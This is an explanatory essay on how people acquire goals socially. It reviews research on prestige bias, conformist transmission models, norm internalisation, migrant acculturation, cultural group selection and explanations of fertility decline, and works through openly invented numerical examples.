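Brand, Heap and colleagues (2020), in *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige in an online social learning task*, tested whether people use prestige when the theory predicts they should. They recruited 269 people for a 100-question quiz in 30 groups, and 225 finished. On each question, participants could answer for themselves or copy someone else in their group. Everyone earned $10, and those who scored above 85% earned a $20 bonus.

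In 20 of the groups, participants who wanted to copy could see the others' scores during the first 40 questions, and they chose the highest scorer about 94% of the time. For the last 60 questions, half of these groups could choose to see either random player numbers or how often each person had been copied earlier, and they clearly preferred the copying record. The other half could choose between the copying record and the earlier scores, and they preferred the scores. Henrich and Gil-White would predict this, since in their theory people use prestige as a substitute for success when they can't see success itself.

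In the remaining ten groups, participants saw only random player numbers from the start, so the record of who had been copied meant nothing. Brand and colleagues found no strong evidence that these participants preferred this record to the player numbers, but the estimate leaned that way and was very uncertain. People may still use prestige when it is worthless. In an earlier experiment by Atkisson and colleagues (2012), adults designing virtual arrowheads used made-up figures for other people's attention about as much as they used real scores.

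The quiz also showed that skill attracts little copying when nobody can see it. The three best players, who each scored over 90%, all happened to be in groups that weren't shown scores, and others copied them only two, three and five times. Access to scores or prestige didn't reliably raise the average result, partly because people seldom copied, and 68 participants never did.

People choosing goals have no scores to guide them, so they may rely on prestige more than the quiz players did, with less reason to think it is a sign of anything good. In one of the team's pilot studies, participants could see one another's favourite hobbies, and they used these as often as prestige to decide whom to copy. They may have wanted to learn from people with similar interests, but there was too little copying in the pilot to be confident.

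When mistakes have serious consequences, people seem to be much more careful. Lightner and Hagen (2021), in *Acculturation and market integration are associated with greater trust among Tanzanian Maasai pastoralists*, asked 225 adults to imagine that a man told them to move their livestock to good grazing about a day's walk away. For some participants, the man had a great deal of *nkanyit*, a kind of respect that the Maasai associate with cattle wealth, good character and helping others. For the rest, he was someone they knew from experience to be generally knowledgeable.

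Participants trusted the two men about equally, and only about a quarter trusted the advice completely. Most said they would check the grazing first (82% of those who heard from the respected man and 86% of those who heard from the knowledgeable one). People from households short of food were more willing to trust the advice, perhaps because they had more to gain from a gamble.

Lightner and Hagen count this against prestige bias, but they compared prestige with known competence, not with an ordinary neighbour. On Henrich and Gil-White's theory, people use prestige as a substitute for knowing who is competent, so a tie is not a bad result for the theory. It does count against any strong version in which people simply follow whoever has the most respect.

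Jiménez and Mesoudi found the wider evidence similarly mixed. Several experiments support the prediction that people attend more to prestigious people. In student project groups, members who thought they knew little gave more help to those they considered experts, which broadly fits the theory that people offer help in exchange for access to experts. Evidence that prestige tracks skill is less consistent. Among the Hadza of Tanzania, a man's reputation as a hunter correlated with his archery skill, bow-drawing strength and knowledge of animal sounds, but not with his eyesight. Among the Tsimane, knowledge of medicinal plants had no clear connection with prestige.

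The central prediction, that people prefer to copy prestigious people, has surprisingly little support in anthropologists' descriptions of traditional societies, though few anthropologists were looking for it. Experiments conflict on whether children copy more pointless actions from high-ranking adults. In one, five-year-olds copied more useless steps from their head teacher than from a visiting researcher or a stranger. In another, children saw two unfamiliar women, and which one bystanders had watched made no difference to the children's copying. A head teacher has authority as well as prestige, so the first result may reflect dominance more than prestige.

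A few of the experiments in the review concern what people like, which is closer to values. In one, women rated men's faces shown beside women described as more or less popular. Participants aged 16 to 25 found the men more attractive when the women beside them were popular, but older participants did not. In another, art experts and laypeople looked at portraits, sometimes after hearing that they belonged to the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Hearing this made little difference to the laypeople, but it made the experts appreciate the portraits more, apparently because they admired the artists more.

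The art experiment fits poorly with the idea that people rely on prestige when they lack expertise, because the experts were the ones who responded to prestige. They had learned which institutions their profession respects, and this influenced their taste, or at least the taste they reported. By contrast, when other researchers attached famous or invented names to quotations, the famous names did not increase how much people liked them.

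### Would sensible people do the same anyway?

The philosopher Azita Chellappoo doubts that these experiments reveal a special bias, partly because researchers use "prestige" to mean different things. In the theory, a prestigious person is someone whom others respect for a valued skill. In Atkisson's experiment, participants saw arrowheads and how long other people had supposedly spent examining them, but never saw a person. Chellappoo compares this to testing whether depression is linked to low serotonin after defining depression as low serotonin. People may also respect or pay attention to someone without copying them. Many people admired Stephen Hawking, for example, but few of them set out to do physics.

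Her other objection is that ordinary reasoning explains much of the evidence just as well. Pregnant women in Fiji avoid certain fish that can contain dangerous toxins. They learn these taboos mainly from older relatives, and some also learn them from respected "wise women", which Henrich and a co-author took as a case of prestige bias. Chellappoo imagines a pregnant woman in Cambridge who asks her mother, her doctor and the health service's website what to avoid, and gives up brie. We don't need an evolved bias to explain this, because she wants a healthy baby and asks people who are likely to know. The Fijian women may be doing the same.

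Celebrities are also a problem for the theory. If learners copy many of a successful person's traits together because they can't tell which ones caused the success, they should copy a star's working habits along with everything else. But Chellappoo observes that many people copy Kylie Jenner's make-up without copying her business practices. One could explain this by pointing out that wearing lipstick takes less money and effort than running a company, but that explanation already assumes that people weigh the money and effort against the benefits.

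Some of these objections have a reasonable reply. Nakata and colleagues partly clarify the definitions by separating prestige that comes from a person's traits from prestige that comes from being copied. And for many purposes the psychology doesn't matter. In the village example, half of the new generation want to move to the city whether they copied out of instinct or after careful thought. Chellappoo accepts a similar point about some models of cultural selection, which require that people in a group become alike but not that any particular bias causes this.

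Her account also works best when people already have the goal. The woman in Cambridge wants a healthy baby before she asks anyone for advice, and she uses reasoning to decide whom to ask. It is harder to see how she could reason her way to a new final goal, since she would have to judge it by something she already wanted. If people do take on final goals from those they admire, a prestige bias would help explain something that reasoning does not easily explain.

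Chellappoo could respond that people admire someone because of what they already value, and then adopt goals that fit those values. A good test would show that a stranger's prestige changes what people want when the change brings them no benefit and they are unaware of the influence. The evidence on art experts comes closest, but appreciating a portrait is a much smaller change than reorganising one's life.

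Learning a method can easily be mistaken for learning a goal, as a case cited by Henrich and colleagues shows. After Angelina Jolie wrote in the *New York Times* about her double mastectomy, thousands of women in several countries sought genetic screening for breast cancer, and the increase lasted more than six months. Her fame clearly helped spread the news. But these women presumably already wanted to avoid cancer, so they more likely learned a method than a goal.

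### Role models who do not mean it

Choosing the right role model doesn't help much if she doesn't hold the goals she professes. A landowner may tell his tenants to value contentment over money because contented tenants cost him less. People who copy others for their prestige are easy to mislead this way, because prestigious people have an audience and often something to gain from it.

In 2009 Henrich proposed that learners protect themselves from being misled by looking for credibility-enhancing displays, which are sacrifices a person would be unlikely to make unless they held the belief or value they profess. If a landowner gives away half his land, his tenants have better reason to think he believes what he preaches.

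A display is evidence of what someone values only if a pretender would lose more than he would gain by making it. Suppose that anyone who takes a vow of poverty gives up something worth 100 units. A woman who values the religious life at 150 will take the vow, and an impostor who would gain 60 from the community's respect will not, so the vow separates them. If the community comes to admire the vow so much that the respect is worth 120, the impostor will take it too. The prestige that a display earns can therefore make it less reliable evidence.

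Jiménez and Mesoudi describe generosity as especially hard to fake, unlike confidence, which people can easily put on. But they also point out that people often inherit wealth, and a gift that would ruin one family would barely affect another. Learners need to know how much the giver sacrificed, which may be as hard to judge as hunting skill.

Religion is an obvious place to look for such displays, because nobody can directly check what another person believes about a god. Lightner and Hagen cite research in which costly rituals signalled trustworthiness among strangers. Henrich's idea implies that children are more likely to grow up believing if their parents fast, give money away or lose business by closing on holy days than if their parents only talk about their faith.

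A link between parents' sacrifices and their children's faith would fit this, but it could have other causes. Parents who make sacrifices for their religion probably also teach it more, choose religious friends and schools, and object more strongly when a child drifts away. Shared genes could also contribute. If researchers rely on adults' memories of childhood, believers may remember their parents' sacrifices better than people who have left the religion do. The most useful study would compare families that belong to the same congregation and talk about religion equally often but differ in what they give up for it.

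Even a convincing display may not be enough to pass on a goal. The role model in White's experiment made a sacrifice by giving away winnings, but children who only watched were not significantly more generous.

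## When do people adopt the goals of the majority?

A young woman who admires nobody in particular may still start hoping to move to the city if she notices that six in ten of her neighbours hope to. Researchers call this conformity, but they use the word for three kinds of behaviour, only one of which makes a majority grow.

### Three things called conformity

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of several lines matched a reference line. The other members of each participant's group were working for him and all named the same wrong line. Some participants then gave the wrong answer too, although people who did the task without this pressure hardly ever made a mistake. Someone who yields in public like this may privately remain just as sure which line was right.

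A learner can also copy a neighbour at random. If 60% of her neighbours hold the same goal, she has a 60% chance of adopting it. On average, 60% of the learners who copy this way adopt the majority's goal, so its share stays the same.

With a conformist bias, her chance of adopting that goal is more than 60%. The majority then grows with each new round of learners.

Efferson, Lalive and colleagues (2007) explain in *Conformists and Mavericks* that Asch's results are not evidence of conformist bias, because the share of participants who gave the wrong answer was smaller than the share of the group that had already given it. The results don't show that people lack the bias either, since Asch's participants could see the right answer for themselves. Measuring the bias requires a question on which people have little information except what others do.

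### How a small majority becomes a large one

Boyd and Richerson described conformist bias with a simple model in the 1980s. In its simplest version, the share of people who hold a goal changes according to

p′ = p + D × p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

where p is the share who hold the goal now, p′ is the share after the next round of learning, and D is the strength of the bias. If D is 0, people copy at random and nothing changes. If D is negative, they favour the minority. The term (2p − 1) is positive for a goal that more than half of people hold and negative for one that fewer than half hold, so a positive D helps the first and hurts the second. The term p(1 − p) shrinks towards zero as people come to agree.

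The formula describes learners who each look at three random people. With probability D, a learner adopts whatever most of the three want. Otherwise, she copies one of them at random. If 60% of a village hold a goal, the chance that at least two of three random people hold it is 64.8%. When D is 0.5, a learner uses each method half the time, so her chance of adopting the goal is halfway between 64.8% and 60%, or 62.4%. In a village where 40% hold the goal, the share falls to 37.6%.

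Changes as small as 2.4 percentage points accumulate over repeated rounds. In the first village, the share of people with the goal reaches 77% after five rounds and 97% after ten, while in the second it has fallen to 3% by then. The villages end up this far apart even though the city is equally attractive from both. If people had copied at random, the shares would have stayed at 60% and 40%, apart from chance variation.

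The same arithmetic makes it hard to establish a new goal. When very few people hold a goal, the formula reduces to roughly p′ = (1 − D)p, so with D at 0.5 it loses about half its holders in each round. The goal might have some appeal of its own, which we can represent by adding s × p(1 − p) to the formula. It will then spread only if

s > D(1 − 2p)

When s is 0.2 and D is 0.5, a goal held by less than 30% of the population becomes less common until something else raises its share above 30%, after which it spreads without help. Prestigious people could raise it past that threshold. In the earlier village example, they increased the share of people who wanted to move from 26% of the population to half in one generation.

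Conformist bias is useful when most people are right. *Copy-the-majority of instances or individuals?* explains that following the majority works very well if each person is more likely to be right than wrong and people decide independently. Efferson and colleagues add that the bias exaggerates whatever tendency already exists, so it makes matters worse if most people lean towards the worse option. It is unclear what it would mean for most people to be right about a final goal, so the usual argument that natural selection would favour this bias applies more clearly to methods than to final goals. Chudek and colleagues note that some models predict that conformist bias should be pervasive, while others imply a much more limited role.

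### Looking for the extra push

Efferson and colleagues had 70 students in Zurich choose between two colours 150 times. One colour paid 38 units on average and the other 30, but payments varied so much that a single one was little evidence of which colour paid more on average. Thirty students saw what they earned after each choice and learned from it. The other 40 saw only how many students in a group of five from the first 30 had picked each colour.

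Afterwards, 28 of the 40 students said they had tended to follow the majority, and their choices were consistent with this. Their estimated D was 0.38, which means that if three of the five individual learners picked red, a student in this group had about a 75% chance of picking it, compared with 60% under random copying. The other 12 had an estimated D of −0.48, but the model fitted their choices badly, and in effect they ignored the majority. This cost them money, because the individual learners' choices improved over time.

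The experiment is good evidence that some people have a conformist bias and others don't. But following the majority never lowered earnings on average, so we can't tell whether the 28 conformists wanted to match other people or only to earn more.

Muthukrishna, Morgan and Henrich (2016), in *The when and who of social learning and conformist transmission*, classed 97% of participants as having a conformist bias. They analysed 74 people who had passed attention checks. Each participant saw between two and six lines for three seconds, picked the longest, saw the real answers of the others in the group, and then answered again for money. In a second experiment, with only two lines at a time, the figure was 85% or 91%, depending on the calculation.

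These percentages are weaker evidence of conformist bias than they look. With two lines in the first experiment, participants who saw 80% of the others choose a line had an estimated 59% chance of switching to it, but conformist bias in the strict sense requires a chance above 80%. The researchers suggest that participants were also judging the lines for themselves, which is reasonable but brings back the problem with Asch's experiment. To classify individuals, the researchers also assumed that a person would switch to an option half the time once its share reached the level of chance, which is 50% when there are two lines. Participants as a group switched half the time only when about 75% of the others had chosen a line.

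A smaller share of the group could sway participants when there were more options. With six lines to choose from, participants switched to an option half the time when only 35% of the others had chosen it, and almost always when 80% had. If 40% of people in a town wear black shirts, that means little when the shops sell two colours, but if they sell ten, there is probably some reason so many people wear black. People deciding what to do with their lives have far more than two options, so two-option experiments may understate the influence of the most popular goal.

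*Evidence for Weak or Linear Conformity but Not for Hyper-Conformity* (Claidière, Bowler and Whiten, 2012) found no disproportionate majority influence in a more ordinary setting. Visitors to Edinburgh Zoo could write or draw answers to questions such as "What do scientists do?" at a desk below a display of 16 earlier answers, and the researchers varied how many of those were written. When all 16 were drawings, 35% of the visitors' cards were mainly text. The figure was 69% when half the display was text and 93% when all of it was. The display clearly influenced visitors, but roughly in proportion to how much of it was text.

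Visitors also slightly preferred writing to drawing. Claidière and colleagues point out that if each session's cards became the next session's display, this preference would raise the share of text to roughly 80%, even if the first display had only drawings. A group can therefore come to agree without any conformist bias. A shared preference pulls every group towards the same outcome, whereas conformist bias can leave neighbouring groups very different from each other.

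Some laboratory studies have found little response to majorities. In one part of *The Evolution of Facultative Conformity Based on Similarity*, just under a fifth of social learners consistently followed the majority. In another part, only four of 44 responded strongly to what others chose, and one of those four always followed the minority. The study suggests that these participants were unwilling to assume they were similar to the people they watched. If so, a person choosing a career might care what most of her classmates want and ignore what most people in the country want.

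The most relevant question for goals is whether people also conform on matters of taste. In *Are people really conformist-biased?*, Eriksson and Coultas (2009) argue that social psychology offers little support for conformist bias, and they found none when they asked about beliefs and preferences, such as whether one brand of chocolate was better than another. In *Conformist Bias in an Information Seeking Situation*, Fujikawa, Yokota and Nakanishi (2024) asked 116 students and 157 online workers in Japan both kinds of question. Participants answered, saw answers attributed to nine imaginary people, and answered again.

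On factual questions, the students' answers shifted sharply with the majority. When three of the nine gave the correct answer, 56% of students gave it, compared with 82% when six did. On attitude questions, the same change in the majority raised support from 63% to 64%. Among the online workers, the corresponding changes were 30 percentage points for facts and about 10 for attitudes. Neither group showed a reliable conformist bias on attitudes.

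This experiment comes closest of these to testing for conformist bias in goals, and its result is evidence against the bias. It isn't strong evidence, because there were only five attitude questions, and two of them, whether pigeons spread disease and whether garlic prevents colds, are about facts. An earlier version of the experiment, which showed every participant all four patterns of answers, found the bias for both kinds of question.

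Researchers also disagree about what would count as evidence of conformity outside the laboratory. One candidate is an S-shaped relationship between how common a behaviour is and how likely newcomers are to adopt it. *Conformity cannot be identified based on population-level signatures* argues that researchers must also check whether learners are copying particular people, such as elders or experts, and doubts that there is yet strong support for conformist bias at all. A later paper, *Sigmoidal Acquisition Curves Are Good Indicators of Conformist Transmission*, defends using the S-shaped relationship as evidence.

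### When the usual thing becomes the right thing

In all these experiments, the majority gave people information but had no power over them. In a village, the majority usually has some power, and a common practice becomes a norm once people blame those who depart from it.

Chudek and Henrich argue that people have a psychology suited to learning norms. Someone whose success depends on dealing with others who follow local rules needs to know those rules. Young children seem quick to treat a regularity as a rule. In experiments that Chudek and colleagues describe, children noticed how people usually did something and then, without being asked, corrected a puppet that did it differently.

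A child who corrects a puppet knows what people are supposed to do, but she may not want to do it herself. Other experiments come closer to showing what people want. Children readily adopt their peers' food preferences and keep them when ranking foods in private. Chudek and colleagues also cite evidence from brain research that seeing other people prefer something can make a person enjoy or desire it more, even when alone. Merely going along with others in public would not explain either result.

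People who have internalised a norm follow it for its own sake, even when nobody would notice a breach. This is puzzling, because following a norm unobserved requires some sacrifice and earns no approval. Gavrilets and Richerson (2017) built a formal model of when a capacity to internalise norms would evolve. A much simpler calculation, with invented numbers, shows the basic trade-off.

Suppose that villagers lose 3 units by keeping a rule, and that their neighbours catch a quarter of breaches and punish each one they catch by 20 units. Breaking the rule then loses a villager 5 units on average, so keeping it is better. A villager who calculates each time, but wrongly thinks she will be caught only one time in ten, expects to lose 2 units and breaks the rule. On average she ends up 2 units worse off than a neighbour who has internalised the rule and never considers breaking it. If only one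 breach in 20 is actually caught, the expected punishment is 1 unit, and the neighbour who has internalised the rule is 2 units worse off. People therefore benefit from internalising a norm when punishment is frequent and they tend to underestimate how frequent it is. The internalised norm can then persist after the punishment stops.

Public yielding can also create norms that few people wanted. Suppose that 30% of adults sincerely want large families and another 40% say they do to avoid criticism. Children can't tell the two groups apart, so it looks to them as if 70% of adults want large families. If they copy what they see with D at 0.5, about 74% of them will sincerely want large families, compared with 30% of the adults.

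### Moving to a new majority

Migrants offer a test of this because they leave one majority and join another. If they keep following an old norm where nobody enforces it, they have probably internalised it. If they adopt local values, they may have learned them from the new majority.

*Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change* (Kunst and Mesoudi, 2024), a review of research on migrants, reports that most migrants keep parts of the culture they grew up with and adopt parts of the new one. Their values tend to move further towards those of the majority when they have fewer neighbours from their own ethnic group.

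A single figure for how fast migrants change would hide this difference between neighbourhoods. Suppose 80% of the host population and 20% of the migrants hold some value. A newcomer who lives entirely among the host population and copies at random has an 80% chance of adopting the value in one round of learning. If 70% of her neighbours are fellow migrants instead, only 38% of the people around her hold the value, and her chance of adopting it falls to the same figure. With a conformist bias of 0.5, these chances become 85% and 35%.

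In this example, the neighbourhood makes a difference of more than 40 percentage points, and conformist bias makes a difference of at most five. Migrants could therefore adopt a new majority's values quickly without any conformist bias. Kunst and Mesoudi propose that conformity helps explain why some migrants adopt the majority's culture and why others, in places where their own group is large, keep theirs, but random copying would produce the same pattern, only slightly weaker.

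Another explanation is that migrants who can afford to choose where they live may settle among the majority because they already like the local way of life. Copying the majority can also have direct benefits, since it is easier to do business with people who share one's expectations. Kunst and Mesoudi report that minority pupils in American schools were more likely to take up English over time when more of the other minority pupils spoke it. But English is useful whatever a pupil's goals are, so these pupils may have been learning a method rather than adopting a goal.

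Refugees often face penalties if they don't assimilate, while migrants who seem to have adopted the majority's culture risk rejection by their own ethnic group. Either pressure can change what people tell researchers without changing what they want. To tell whether migrants' goals had changed or only their answers, a study would have to follow migrants whom the authorities had assigned to neighbourhoods at random, and ask about values that bring no practical advantage.

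Greater happiness does not seem to be why migrants combine two cultures. Psychologists long assumed that this mixture was best for wellbeing, but a reanalysis of an influential study found a much weaker link than expected, and an analysis of studies that followed people over time found no consistent effect. These findings make social learning a more plausible explanation for the mixture, but they don't show which kind of social learning would be responsible.

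### Competition between whole groups

If groups keep different goals for long enough, they may compete. In cultural group selection, a norm or goal spreads because groups that hold it last longer, grow faster or attract more imitators than other groups. A village whose members want to share food may survive a famine that destroys its neighbour, even though each family would eat better if it hoarded while everyone else shared.

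Competition between groups can spread a goal only if the goal is more common in some groups than in others. Suppose two villages are the same size, and 60% of people hold a goal in one and 40% in the other. Only 4% of the variation in that goal is between the villages, and the rest is between people in the same village. If the shares are 97% and 3%, about 88% of the variation is between the villages. Conformist bias increases the difference between villages because people in each one tend to adopt the position of its majority. For this reason, Efferson and colleagues describe conformist bias as important to the theory of competition between groups, along with the punishment of people who break norms and the imitation of success.

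Migration reduces the differences between groups that conformist bias maintains. Suppose that after each round of learning, 5% of the people in each village swap places with people from the other. With D at 0.5, the villages stay clearly different, settling at about 87% and 13%. If 10% swap places, the difference eventually disappears. Conformist bias can therefore keep groups different only if it is strong enough relative to the movement between them, and the experiments leave its strength very uncertain.

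The theory's supporters also disagree with their critics about how much group competition can achieve. In 2008, Lehmann and several collaborators published models in which a form of cultural transmission made it harder for altruism to evolve. Boyd and Richerson's side replied with their own models and with historical examples of cultures that had displaced others. In any case, competition through war and raiding is probably too slow to explain changes in what people want from one generation to the next. Soltis, Boyd and Richerson estimated in 1995 that it would take 500 to 1,000 years to spread a cultural trait.

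Goals can spread between groups much faster by imitation than by conquest, because people can simply copy a more successful neighbouring group. But it is then hard to say what the idea of a group adds to the explanation. If a farmer sees that the next village is richer and adopts its goals, success bias, the tendency of individuals to copy successful people, already explains what he did. As with the hunter's third feather, he may also be copying something that did not cause the success, since the village may be rich because of its soil.

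Even where competition between groups is strong, it favours goals that help a group last, grow or win. A wish to die bravely in battle can help the group while shortening the lives of the people who hold it.

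## How can a goal spread when nobody designed it to?

A goal can become more common even if the people who hold it have fewer children than others and don't especially benefit their group, as long as it helps them reach positions where others learn from them. Boyd and Richerson have argued this since the 1980s, and their main example is the goal of having a professional career.

In the Overcoming Bias post *Hail Richerson & Boyd*, Hanson quotes an explanation from Richerson and Boyd's book *Not by Genes Alone*. Modern economies need managers, politicians and other professionals. Many people compete for these jobs because they bring high pay and respect. Those who put off marriage and children to study and build a career have an advantage. Other people look up to those who succeed and copy their priorities. In *Maladaptive ideas*, Collins points out that even childless professionals can pass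 on their goals to students, employees and subordinates.

Biologists would call such a goal maladaptive, meaning that it lowers its holders' survival or reproduction.

### Parents and teachers

An example with invented numbers shows when teachers have more influence than parents. Suppose 10% of couples put career before family and have one child each, while all other couples have two. Then only about 5% of the next generation have career-minded parents. If career-minded people are also five times as likely as others to become teachers, they make up about 36% of teachers.

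If young people take 30% of their goals from teachers and the rest from parents, the share who put career first is 0.3 × 36% + 0.7 × 5%, or about 14%. The goal has spread even though its holders had half as many children as other couples. If young people take only 10% of their goals from teachers, the share falls to about 8%. The goal neither spreads nor declines when they take about 16% of their goals from teachers.

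In general, the share in the next generation is

p′ = t × kp / (kp + 1 − p) + (1 − t) × bp / (bp + 1 − p)

where p is the share now, t is the fraction of goals that young people take from teachers, k is how many times likelier career-minded people are to become teachers, and b is how many children they have for each child that others have. In the example, k is 5 and b is 0.5.

With t at 30%, the career goal reaches 31% after five generations and levels off at about 42%. By then nearly four in five teachers are career-minded, so their share can grow little further, while parents' influence still works against the career goal. The average family has shrunk from 1.9 children to just under 1.6.

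Wanting a career, unlike wanting to move to the city in the earlier village example, helps people get positions in which others learn from them, so the effect repeats in each generation. If k were 1, the career goal would become less common no matter how much young people learned at school, as long as they learned anything from their parents.

Nobody knows the real value of t. Richerson and Boyd write that several independent studies found little cultural transmission within families. The Aka study found that parents were extremely important, but it was about practical skills. The example also assumes that pupils pick up a teacher's priorities along with her subject. In an experiment Richerson and Boyd describe, people who heard an expert's opinion on student activism were as likely to adopt it when the expert's field was the Ming dynasty as when it was activism. This supports the assumption,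 but adopting an opinion about student protests is much easier than deciding not to have a second child.

The value of t can also change as the goal spreads. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* (Colleran, 2016), a review of the field's models, describes one by Ihara and Feldman in which parents pass on a liking for education. As education becomes more common, young people learn more from teachers and less from their parents, and a preference for small families spreads too. In the example, a town could start with t at 10%, where the career goal is becoming less common, and raise t past the break-even point by building schools.

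Some biologists argue that the behaviour people learn from one another should tend to help them reproduce. Rogers (1988) sets out their reasoning in *Does biology constrain culture*. If learned behaviour tended to reduce reproduction, natural selection would have altered or destroyed the capacity for culture.

Natural selection can preserve a habit of copying that sometimes does harm, provided it helps on balance. Someone who copies admired people learns how to hunt and which plants to avoid, but may also learn to want something that leaves her with fewer children. Mass schooling and professional careers are also too recent for selection to have had much time to respond. In *A Simple Dual Inheritance Model*, Boyd and Richerson praise the view that genes and culture jointly determine behaviour, and reject the view that either does so alone.

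### Houses that keep getting bigger

Prestige can also push a goal far beyond what first made it worth admiring. Suppose villagers admire people with large houses because only a good farmer can afford one. Young people who copy these farmers learn to want a large house and to judge others by their houses. They build larger houses than their parents did. Their children learn the same habit, but by then a house has to be larger still to impress anyone.

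Researchers call it a runaway process when a trait and the preference for it increase together. Mesoudi gives enormous mansions as an example and compares them to peacocks' tails. Peahens that prefer long tails tend to have sons with long tails and daughters that share the preference, so both can increase.

The houses grow because villagers compare people with one another. If the average house is 100 square metres and each generation builds to match the houses it admires, which are 20% larger than average, the average reaches about 250 square metres after five generations and 620 after ten, though nobody at the start wanted a house that large. Eventually the villagers will run out of money or land. If they had instead admired anyone whose house kept the family warm and dry, the growth would have stopped once most houses did so.

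A large house may stop being evidence of good farming long before that, for instance once anyone can borrow the money to build one. Villagers who have learned to admire large houses for their own sake will still want them, because what their ancestors wanted as a sign of good farming has become a final goal for them.

How often this happens is uncertain. In *Culture and the Evolutionary Process*, Boyd and Richerson list only "possible examples". People might also build bigger houses because they have become richer and like the space. Stronger evidence would be people spending a rising share of their income on a display, and learners admiring the biggest spenders even when they could see who was successful.

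A runaway contest can also produce something useful. *Runaway Social Selection in Human Evolution* discusses the biologist Richard Alexander's proposal that our ancestors competed in a runaway contest of "social cleverness", which includes language and the ability to build coalitions.

Schooling may combine the two outcomes. Students learn something useful from a degree, but if employers prefer whoever has the most education, parents have a reason to buy their children more education than other children get. Each child then costs more to raise, and some evolutionary researchers think this sort of competition helped bring down birth rates.

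### Why did people start having fewer children?

Over the past 200 years, people in very different religions, economies and cultures have increasingly limited their families to about two children or fewer. This is hard to explain as ordinary natural selection, because it happened while food and money were becoming more plentiful. This shift to smaller families is the main real-world test of Boyd and Richerson's argument.

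The prestige explanation is that successful people had fewer children and others copied them. This partly fits the historical pattern, since birth rates fell first among wealthier people in technologically advanced countries. Colleran also describes the decline spreading to neighbouring groups at lower and lower levels of economic development, especially where they shared a language, ethnicity or religion. If only the local advantages and disadvantages of having children mattered, a poor region should not have small families earlier because its neighbours have them. A simulation by Borenstein, Kendal and Feldman reproduces this pattern by letting preferences pass between groups that differ in education.

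Direct evidence of copying is mixed. Colleran reports strong effects consistent with cultural transmission in populations where fertility decline is well advanced, citing, among other work, a study of contraceptive use in rural Poland. Researchers have found transmission harder to detect in populations at an early stage of the decline, and studies of who adopts contraception within social networks are inconclusive. But if hardly anyone in a village uses contraception, a lack of copying could mean that people are conforming to an older norm.

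Most models of the prestige explanation also assume that high-status people already have small families. Richerson and Boyd attribute those small families to competition among many people for few top positions. Colleran points out that most people can become parents, but only one person can become chief executive. This competition would explain why ambitious people delay having children, but not why so many people came to care more about winning it than about having another child.

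It also matters which successful people a couple looks up to. Suppose richer labourers average three children and poorer ones two and a half, while richer professionals average two and poorer ones one and a half. Within each group, richer people have more children, even though professionals are richer than labourers and have fewer children. Some researchers suspect that a similar pattern is hidden in the real data. If so, a labourer who copied his richer workmates would have more children, and he would have fewer only if he copied professionals.

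Newson, Postmes and colleagues (2006) propose in *Influences on Communication about Reproduction* that the important change was in whom people talk to. Relatives have a genetic interest in one another's children, so they should encourage childbearing slightly more than friends or colleagues do. When people move away for school and work, relatives make up a smaller share of the people they talk to, and the family size people consider proper gradually shrinks. For example, a couple who believe every child needs their own bedroom will stop at two children in a three-bedroom house.

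Small changes in what people want can add up. Suppose that hearing only from relatives in a round of conversation would raise the family size people think ideal by 0.02 children, and hearing only from others would lower it by 0.02. If relatives do 80% of the talking, the ideal rises by 0.012 per round. If they do 30%, it falls by 0.008 per round, which at ten rounds a year would lower it by two children in 25 years. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how many such rounds there are.

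Newson and colleagues tested for the difference by having 379 women, most of them British, read a story in which a childless woman, Nicola, asks an older woman whether to have a baby. The older woman was either Nicola's mother or a friend, chosen at random. Participants wrote the older woman's reply and then gave their own opinion.

When Nicola was happily married and comfortably off, participants who had played her mother had about twice the odds of thinking she should get pregnant as those who had played the friend, though that difference could be due to chance. When her husband was dying, those who had played her mother had about a quarter of the odds of those who had played the friend. Newson and colleagues interpret this as mothers favouring whichever choice would help Nicola raise children successfully. Social norms mattered more. When Nicola was single and planned to raise a child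 without a father, participants' odds of favouring pregnancy were only about an eighth of what they were when her husband was dying.

There are two problems with this as evidence for their theory. First, the theory is about what relatives say to each other, but playing the mother reliably changed only participants' private opinions and had no detectable effect on the replies they wrote. Second, the "mothers" were keener on well-timed babies, not on babies in general. In a village where times are usually hard, mothers like these might often advise waiting. Colleran notes that relatives' influence on family size varies a great deal in practice.

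In support of the theory, the first people in a population to limit the size of their families tend to have wider social networks. But through a wide network, people also meet professionals they admire and hear about jobs they can apply for. Relatives provide childcare as well as advice, so children become more expensive to raise when relatives move away.

That last point is part of the economic explanations. In a wage economy, education raises earnings, so parents may do better by having fewer children and spending more on each. Having a child also costs someone with a good job more in lost income. When Shenk and three colleagues compared the explanations directly in 2013, they found stronger support for economic models than for the others.

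Some evolutionary researchers have suggested that small families might eventually leave more descendants, because well-educated children with larger inheritances would be better able to have and raise children of their own. Goodman and colleagues (2012) found evidence against this. In the modern population they studied, low fertility improved descendants' social and economic position but left families with fewer descendants in the long run.

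Hanson combines the economic and prestige explanations. He argues that rich parents with fewer children can spend more on each one, which raises the children's status, and that people who copy high-status families also copy their small size. In *Fertility Fall From Selection Neglect*, he compares this to the mistake junior academics make when they take big risks because the most famous scholars did so early on, and overlook that most moderately successful academics did safe and rather dull research. He thinks his explanation fits elites of earlier centuries better than people today, for whom he prefers Richerson and Boyd's account of long career preparation.

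The Amish and the Hutterites, Anabaptist communities in North America, are fairly wealthy but still have large families. Their case shows that wealth alone doesn't make families small, but it fits all three explanations. Richerson and Boyd attribute the large families to customs that keep outside influences away. Anabaptists also live among many relatives, as Newson's theory requires. And if they have less use for long schooling than other Americans, an economist would expect them to have larger families.

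The explanations may also answer different questions. A couple who want three children but can afford only one have the same goal as their grandparents but face higher costs, while a couple who want one child because they admire people with small families have a different goal. If childcare and housing became free, the first couple would have more children and the second might not. As with the Brazilian soap operas, birth records don't show which goal a couple has, so researchers would have to ask how many children people would want if money were no obstacle.

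Economics and culture overlap. Economists can explain why a degree is a good investment, but employers and families decided over generations how much a degree should count for.

### Values that change when life is safe

The political scientist Ronald Inglehart offered an explanation that doesn't need role models. He argued that people prioritize whatever was scarce when they were growing up. Those who grow up with hunger or war put security and order first, while those who can take survival for granted care more about expressing themselves and choosing how to live. He thought these early priorities mostly last, so a society's values change as younger generations replace older ones.

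Suppose three generations of adults are the same size, and 20% of people who grew up poor and 60% of people who grew up secure put self-expression first. When the first secure generation reaches adulthood, the share among all adults rises from 20% to 33%. It reaches 47% with the next generation and 60% with the one after. The share triples even though no adult changes her mind and nobody copies anyone.

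Inglehart applied this to family size. When many children died young, societies needed norms that kept birth rates high. Once most children survived, those norms lost their purpose, and people became freer to decide whether to have children.

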